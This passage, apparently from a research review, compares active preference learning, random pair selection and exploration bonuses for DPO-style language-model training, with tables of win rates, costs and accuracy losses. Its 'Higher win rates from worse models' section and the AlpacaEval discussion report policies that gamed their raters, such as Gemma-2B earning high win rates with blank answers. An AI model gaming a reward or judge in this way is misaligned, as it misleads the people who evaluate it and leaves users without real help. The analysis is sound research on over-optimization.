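| Rater | Combinations | Random had the higher win rate | APL had the higher win rate | Large accuracy losses, random | Large accuracy losses, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
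| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, and Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little or no benefit. With the GPT-5 raters, APL did worse than random pairs. On harmlessness prompts, Qwen3-1.7B won 85.1 percent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66.4 percent after training on APL's pairs, with standard deviations of about 1 point. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-5 itself as the rater, Qwen2.5-7B won 54.7 percent with random pairs and 49.0 percent with APL, so training with APL did not improve on the starting model.

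APL also took 20.2 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds rather than 9 for one cycle of collecting pairs and updating the policy. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. At $4 an hour for the processor, the additional 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents. With human raters, saving even a few labels per cycle could easily cover that expense. With a reward model as the rater, labels cost almost nothing, so there is little to save.

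APL did better at avoiding collapses in accuracy. When Gemma-2B learned from random pairs on harmlessness prompts, its accuracy on the standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the rater and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With APL, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. The standard deviation for random pairs with Beaver was 15.9, about what would result if one run had lost 28 points and the other two almost nothing. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often such a collapse would occur. APL also didn't prevent losses on UltraFeedback, where Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average with both random selection and APL when Skywork was the rater.

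Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because pretraining has already made modern models' answers varied and informative, but they did not measure how varied the candidates were. A simpler possible reason is that APL picks the pairs that the policy's implicit reward already separates most confidently, whereas an ensemble looks for pairs whose outcome is uncertain for lack of data. APL's first stage, as written, also sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, so it favours prompts that receive long answers. The experiment is good evidence against APL's selection rule, but it did not test ensembles, other measures of uncertainty or any bonus in the loss. It also compared only final results, so it can't show whether APL learned faster from the first few thousand labels.

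### Higher win rates from worse models

The most extreme collapse in Oh and colleagues' experiments shows how misleading a win rate can be. They tracked 16 test answers while Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as the rater:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

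By the end, the model gave no answers, yet its win rate against the starting model was above 70 percent. A blank answer can't be harmful, so a reward model trained for safety may prefer it to a real one. Xiong and colleagues had used a model that never answers as a hypothetical example of what happens without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here the model stopped answering even though the DPO loss includes that penalty.

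This is an example of over-optimization, in which a policy learns to exploit its rater's errors. Not all the collapsed answers were blank. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama-3.2-3B trained with DeBERTa said that an election had not been rigged. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on random pairs with the same rater, won 97.9 percent of its comparisons, but its accuracy on the standard tests fell by 5.3 points, with little variation between seeds.

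In other cases the problem was visible in the win rate. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on harmlessness prompts, random selection had an average win rate of 73.7 percent with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Two runs near 96 percent and one near 29 percent would produce those figures, so the run that lost its abilities probably lost most of its comparisons as well. Collapses also occurred with Skywork, a stronger rater. On UltraFeedback, random selection with Skywork led to large average losses of accuracy in all three models tested.

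Exploration could make over-optimization worse. An exploration bonus moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses, and a reward model is more likely to misjudge responses unlike those in its training data. If it scores such a response too highly, further labels from it will repeat the mistake. The usual argument for optimism assumes that the labels reflect what people want.

The papers on bonuses found no general loss of ability, so collapses like Gemma-2B's are unlikely to explain the gains they report. In Xie and colleagues' main comparison, XPO finished slightly ahead of DPO on all five academic tests. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Between the first and third rounds, DPO's score fell from 77.8 to 72.9 percent, while XPO's fell only from 76.6 to 76.0 percent. In the DEPO paper, however, DPO's score rose from 76.7 to 77.4 percent. Chen and colleagues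 used nine academic tests, and SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two, so no method had a clear advantage.

Milder over-optimization of the AlpacaEval judge is harder to rule out. SE-POPO's 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 39.30 that Chen and colleagues list for a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three rounds of training are unlikely to have made the smaller model more capable in general than the larger one. Preference training more probably taught it a style that GPT-4 rates highly, so the 2 to 5 points that an exploration bonus adds may mostly reflect style.

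### What simulated raters leave out

All the experiments in this comparison of bonuses and selection rules used simulated raters, which make large tests affordable but can change which method looks best. In the GEB and SELM experiments, the rater ranked the responses and the method treated the higher-ranked one as preferred. These labels contain no random noise, so a single comparison shows which of two responses the rater prefers. With human raters and a reward gap of 1, about 20 comparisons would be needed. A method that produces a rare good answer once therefore gets full credit for finding it in a simulation, but with human raters it would have to keep producing that answer until there were enough labels to show that it was preferred.

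People also disagree with one another and change their standards, but they notice some failures that reward models miss. A human rater would be very unlikely to prefer blank answers 70 percent of the time. Human labels might therefore make exploration safer as well as more expensive. *CharacterFlywheel* used human annotators over many rounds but did not compare an exploration bonus with ordinary sampling.

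The models in these experiments are also small by current standards. Those trained with exploration bonuses had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest policy in the work on ensembles had 9 billion. Oh and colleagues note that scale could increase or reduce the gains. A larger model may already give good answers often enough for random pairs to suffice, or its training may behave in ways that can't be predicted from small models. Larger models also attempt harder problems, and even a strong model may almost never solve the hardest of these by chance.
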